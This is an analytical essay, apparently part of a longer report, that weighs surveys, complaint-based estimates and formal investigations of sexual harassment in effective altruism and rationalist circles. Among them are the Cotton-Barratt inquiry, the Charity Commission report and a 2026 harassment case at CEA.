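CEA's only known response to Huet came in the same discussion, where a member of its Community Health team described the inquiries already under way, including the team's own study of women's experiences in EA, but did not address Huet's allegations. No public statement on the article by MIRI, CFAR or Open Philanthropy is known, and Yudkowsky does not appear to have published a general reply.

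General descriptions of the rationalists have since cited Huet's article. A copy of Wikipedia's entry on the movement, hosted by PrivacyTools, quotes her view that the movement's taste for extremes can "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior". The entry then mentions the allegations of sexual misconduct and attributes the word "pervasive" to the women who made them, which is more careful than Huet's own phrase, "distressingly common".

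## What surveys and formal investigations show

Huet's eight interviews could not show how common harassment was in the circles she described, and nobody appears to have published a survey of those circles. The closest substitutes are a 2018 survey of a rationalist blog's readers and a count of the complaints that reach CEA. The evidence on how organisations handled complaints is better, because lawyers and a charity regulator have examined Effective Ventures and CEA, but their inquiries centred on England and did not look into the Bay Area scene.

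### A survey of blog readers

In 2018, Scott Alexander, the blogger who disputed Taylor's explanation of her breakdown, surveyed readers of his blog Slate Star Codex. *SSC Survey Results* (2018) reports that 8,077 people took part. Alexander asked whether anyone had ever sexually harassed or assaulted them, at work or elsewhere, and whether they had made advances that the other person probably saw that way.

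Among the 99 women who identified as effective altruists, 18% reported harassment at work, compared with 20% of the 270 other women. Outside work, the figures were 57% and 61%. A slightly smaller share of EA men than of other men admitted to harassing people, both at work (2.1% against 2.9%) and elsewhere (16.2% against 16.5%). None of these differences was statistically significant. With only 99 EA women, the survey could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in harassment at work runs from about 11 percentage points lower among EA women to about 7 points higher.

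The questions also covered respondents' whole lives. In Slate Star Codex's *Highlights From The Comments On Survey Harassment Rates* (2018), one reader who worked in research explained that they had answered yes because of "grabby" customers at a restaurant where they worked as a teenager. Similarly, a woman whose boss harassed her at 19 and who discovered EA at 25 would count as an EA woman who had experienced harassment. The comparison is therefore better evidence about which women join EA than about how often they are harassed there.

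Alexander then looked only at Californians, to try to get closer to EA's own social circles, and the result reversed. EA women in California were more likely than other Californian women to report harassment on several measures. They were also younger and much more likely to be bisexual or polyamorous. Adjusting for sexuality and polyamory did not remove the gap, and Alexander did not adjust for age. Younger women have had fewer years in which to experience harassment, but they may also be more willing to call something harassment.

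This is the closest any published figure comes to the scene Huet described, and it gives her account some support. But Alexander gave no percentages for the subgroups, which he warned were very small, and he did not think the data supported a conclusion either way.

Comparing EA's 18% with a figure from another survey is also not a sound way to judge EA, because the wording of the question affects the answers. Alexander noted that about 12% of women say yes when a survey simply asks whether they have experienced harassment at work, but as many as 85% do when it lists specific behaviours.

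### An estimate from complaints

In May 2026, the EA Forum post *EA sexual harassment* used complaints to CEA to estimate a yearly rate of sexual misconduct. CEA's Community Health team had reported handling about 19 cases of interpersonal harm in 2021. The post classed three to six of them as clearly involving sexual misconduct and estimated the community at 4,700 to 10,000 people. That gives a range of 0.03% a year (three cases among 10,000 people) to 0.13% (six among 4,700).

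For a base rate to compare against, the author used the yearly counts that Harvard, Stanford and MIT publish of complaints under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. The number of people who disclosed an incident equaled 0.6% to 2% of the number of students and staff, and the number of formal investigations equaled 0.09% to 0.17%. The author was not convinced that EA was unusually bad, and would have guessed that another community with the same evidence was "probably better than most communities".

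One problem is that EA has relatively few women. In a 2024 survey of the movement, women and non-binary people made up 29% of respondents who did not work at EA organisations. The table assumes that every complainant is a woman. If women are 29% of the community, the number at risk falls to between about 1,360 and 2,900, and the yearly rate rises to between 0.10% and 0.44%. The universities' rates only about double, because roughly half of their students and staff are women.

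| Reports per year | Share of everyone | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual misconduct cases known to CEA | 0.03–0.13% | 0.10–0.44% |
| University disclosures | 0.6–2% | about 1.2–4% |
| University formal investigations | 0.09–0.17% | about 0.18–0.34% |

EA still comes out well below the universities on disclosures, but it is no longer clearly below them on formal investigations.

A more serious problem is that the estimate counts reports to one team, not incidents. At an American university, many employees must pass on any complaint they hear, so most complaints end up in the same office. Someone who complains about a colleague at an EA organisation would normally go to that organisation's managers, and CEA might never hear of it. Also, many of the people counted as effective altruists only donate or read the forum, so they have little contact with anyone who might harass them, whereas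 students share a campus. Both differences make EA look safer than it is.

One commenter suggested that the estimate might be about 300 times too low. Another pointed out that even a hundredfold increase would imply thousands of incidents in a community of a few thousand people. The first commenter then suggested a smaller correction, which the author took to be between 2 and 20 times. The author replied that the conclusion would still hold because EA's rate was 20 to 50 times lower than the universities'. But the post's figures don't support this. The bottom of the range for university disclosures is less than five times the top of the EA range, and a twentyfold correction would raise the EA range to between 0.6% and 2.6%, about the same as the universities'.

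The author recognised that the number of reports can be misleading, and gave the example of Durham University in England. After Durham made it easier to report sexual assault, it ranked at or near the top of British universities for reported assaults for several years.

Women who replied to the post described very different experiences. One said that men had flirted with her or asked inappropriate questions at more than half of the ten or so EA conferences she had attended, but at none of about twenty other professional conferences. She had not reported any of it, partly because EA is both a profession and a social circle and she was unsure of the rules. Another, who had moved from EA to a job in Washington, said that drunken older men routinely groped women at work events there. When something similar happened to her at an AI policy event with ties to EA, she found the organisers more helpful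 than she would have expected elsewhere.

Other commenters doubted that the comparison mattered. A woman who had organised EA events said she would rather make them safer than find out whether they were worse than average. That makes sense for an organiser, who should try to prevent harassment whatever the rate elsewhere. But a woman choosing between an EA job and another one needs the comparison, as two other commenters pointed out, because if she is warned away from EA she could end up somewhere worse.

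### The ratio of men to women

A shortage of women could also raise the risk to each of them, even if men in EA behave no worse than other men. If 1% of men harass women, a group of 900 men and 100 women would have 9 harassers per 100 women, compared with 1 per 100 in a group of 500 men and 500 women. If 29% of members are women, as in the estimate above, the number of harassers per woman would be about two and a half times as high as in an evenly mixed group.

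This calculation assumes that the same share of men harass women whatever the ratio of men to women, and that each harasser targets a fixed number of women however many are present. If each harasser instead targets one in ten of the women around him, the risk to each woman depends only on the number of harassers. Having 9 harassers instead of 5 then makes the risk 1.8 times as high, rather than nine times. With 29% women, it is only about 1.4 times as high.

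Alexander expected more harassment in male-dominated fields and recorded his prediction before he analysed his 2018 Slate Star Codex survey. Instead, 12% of women in science, technology and other traditionally male fields reported harassment at work, against 25% in more evenly mixed fields. But he had asked women which field they worked in now and whether anyone had ever harassed them at work, so some of the harassment happened in earlier jobs. A reader also pointed to a Pew poll in which women in mostly male workplaces reported more harassment. The shortage of women in EA is a reason to suspect a higher risk, but it doesn't show how common harassment is there.

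### When underreporting cancels out

After Huet's article, a LessWrong commenter objected to comparisons with base rates because most sexual assaults go unreported, which the commenter called an "iceberg effect". Another replied that underreporting happens everywhere, so it should cancel out.

Underreporting cancels out in a comparison of two communities only if women report the same share of incidents in both. Suppose there are 100 incidents per 1,000 women in one community and 50 in the other. If women in both report one incident in ten, the counts are 10 and 5, so the first is still twice the second. If women in the first community report only one in twenty, both counts are 5.

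People in EA may be less likely to report misconduct because a few people control many of its jobs and grants, and women may not know which organisation is responsible for a complaint. They may also be more likely to report it because CEA has staff who handle complaints and an online form for anonymous reports, which many communities lack. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

An anonymous survey avoids some of this, because women can answer without accusing anyone. But it misses women who have left and those who stayed away because of what they had heard. Their absence would make a community look safer than it was, especially if the women who left did so because of harassment.

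### The unpublished data

CEA had begun collecting better evidence before Huet's article. *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women* (Low, Oak and Grabowski, 2023) announced the project on 14 February 2023, three weeks before the article. Low and Oak had started work in December 2022, after what Low called "a couple of very sad posts by women" on the EA Forum. They planned to combine existing survey data, feedback from conferences and reports to the Community Health team, and were open to finding that things were "really bad" or "not all that bad".

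The project eventually included about 40 interviews and produced a long internal document and recommendations to some EA organisations and groups. A team member later said that a public version had not appeared "for some bureaucratic reasons".

CEA's Community Health team also requested a survey mainly about sexual harassment and gender-related experiences. Rethink Priorities, which Ivy had preferred to an outside firm, ran it. In December 2023, Moss invited people to take it alongside a more general survey (*Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*). In March 2024, Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers published findings from the general survey (*Updates on Community Health Survey Results*), but no published results from the harassment survey are known.

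CEA's unpublished findings would have covered EA directly, which the blog survey did not. They would not have been conclusive, since people with something to report might have been more likely to respond. CEA may have had good reasons to protect participants, but it could have released totals without identifying anyone. Because it kept the findings private, outsiders had to argue from the responses of 99 blog readers and a handful of complaints.

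### The Cotton-Barratt investigation

Owen Cotton-Barratt was the board member of EV's UK charity who had a job candidate stay at his home, according to TIME. Later in February 2023, Zabel, Beckstead and colleagues wrote for the board that the incident had happened more than five years earlier and that Julia Wise of CEA had learned of it in 2021. Wise told the full boards of the UK and US charities only after TIME had published. Cotton-Barratt resigned on 11 February 2023. The boards then commissioned the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills to lead an investigation into his conduct and the Community Health team's response.

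The EV boards announced in 2024 that Cotton-Barratt had repeatedly expressed sexual or romantic interest in women who were younger and less influential than he was, and that several of them were upset by it. Some of this happened after Wise had told him his behaviour was inappropriate. In at least one case, according to the boards, he kept trying to contact a woman who had asked him to stop. They concluded that he had caused "substantial harm" and should have foreseen some of it. They banned him from EV's activities for two years from his resignation and required him to complete training on sexual misconduct before returning.

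Cotton-Barratt replied that his actions were "wrong and harmful" and that the findings gave a broadly accurate impression. But he was confused by the finding about continued contact, and a commenter who had read his longer response said Cotton-Barratt had written evidence against it. Outsiders can't resolve this because only the boards and their legal teams have seen the investigators' full report.

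The boards also found that the Community Health team had made important but unintentional mistakes. Wise was a friend of Cotton-Barratt's, and the team had no rule requiring her to hand the case to a colleague. It also had no policy on when to alert the boards, and it had not done enough to get more information from at least one of the women. The boards considered firing or suspending staff but instead ordered the team to write formal policies. Wise apologised. When someone asked whether anyone would have investigated Cotton-Barratt without the TIME article, she said she hoped she would have realised there was more to do, but "it's possible I wouldn't have".

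Wise's account also shows that complaints are a poor measure of conduct. She knew of four situations involving Cotton-Barratt, but only the woman in TIME's article had complained to her. Wise heard about another from a third party, found out about one by asking a woman on a hunch, and learned of the last from Cotton-Barratt.

The investigation supports Huet's claim that these communities could fail women who complained. As with CFAR and Dill, the reasons were ordinary. In this case they were friendship and a lack of rules, and the boards did not mention any appeal to the danger from AI. The investigators spoke only to women whom Wise already knew to have had relevant dealings with Cotton-Barratt, so their findings can't show how many other men in Britain or California behaved this way.

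### The Charity Commission's report

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, was already investigating EV's UK charity because of its links to FTX. On 12 February 2023, the day after Cotton-Barratt resigned, the trustees reported a "historic safeguarding incident" involving a former trustee. The Commission did not name him, but the date and details match Cotton-Barratt's case.

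The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that the trustees had investigated the incident on their own initiative. It reported that they had found no "systematic or wider issues of a similar nature" within the charity beyond this "isolated serious incident". The trustees had revised their safeguarding policies, but the Commission still saw room for improvement and gave them formal advice.

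The word "isolated" is hard to reconcile with the boards' finding that Cotton-Barratt had upset several women on several occasions. The Commission may have meant that nobody else in the charity had behaved this way, or that only one incident had been serious enough to report to it. It concluded that there had been weaknesses in the charity's governance, which the trustees had tried to correct as soon as they could. In a statement on the day of publication, Effective Ventures (2024) said that the Commission had found "no wrongdoing", a phrase the Commission did not use.

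The report offers some reassurance about the charity's trustees, but very little about the people Huet described. The Commission examined how one British charity protected its money and managed its affairs, so it had no reason to investigate what happened at parties in Berkeley. It relied on the trustees' own investigation of the safeguarding incident.

### The 2026 case at CEA

In February 2026, a former member of CEA's events team described on the EA Forum how CEA had handled her complaint of sexual harassment. In November 2024, a colleague had sent several people, including the chief executive, a document that discussed her private life in sexual terms. For about nine months, none of the recipients acted to protect her. She knew about the document only because one of them had told her informally. She wrote that the Community Health team tried to help, but that CEA told it to leave the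 matter to human resources.

She complained formally in August 2025. Outside lawyers concluded that the document was harassment, but CEA kept the man on and expected both to work in the same office. She resigned and appealed to the board. A second outside investigator found that the conduct was sexual harassment under Britain's Equality Act and that CEA had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The man had left by the end of the appeal, after a process that CEA had started. CEA paid her a settlement and did not ask her to keep quiet.

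The chief executive apologised publicly and said he was among those whose actions had harmed her. He said the document was mainly a complaint about a colleague's behaviour, and that staff had focused on that complaint and on following "a standard HR process". She could not accept this, because several senior people had read the document and none had acted. She also did not know whether CEA had changed course because of the second investigation or because she had said she would write about it.

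This is the best-documented failure in the controversy. The harassment was in writing, two outside reviews confirmed it, and the organisation admitted its mistakes. It also came after CEA revised its anti-harassment policy in response to an earlier case. Since it concerns a single workplace in Oxford, it is not evidence of how often women in the Bay Area experience harassment.

CEA told the second investigator that its employees valued being able to speak very candidly to their managers, but he did not consider that a mitigating factor. This suggests how a community's ideals can become an excuse, though the ideal here was openness rather than saving the world from AI.

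In the discussion of the May 2026 estimate, the complainant wrote that she had previously guessed EA was about the same as comparable communities, but was no longer sure. She did not argue from her own case that EA was worse than other places. In her original post, she said that many women in EA had told her about harassment they had never reported to the Community Health team.
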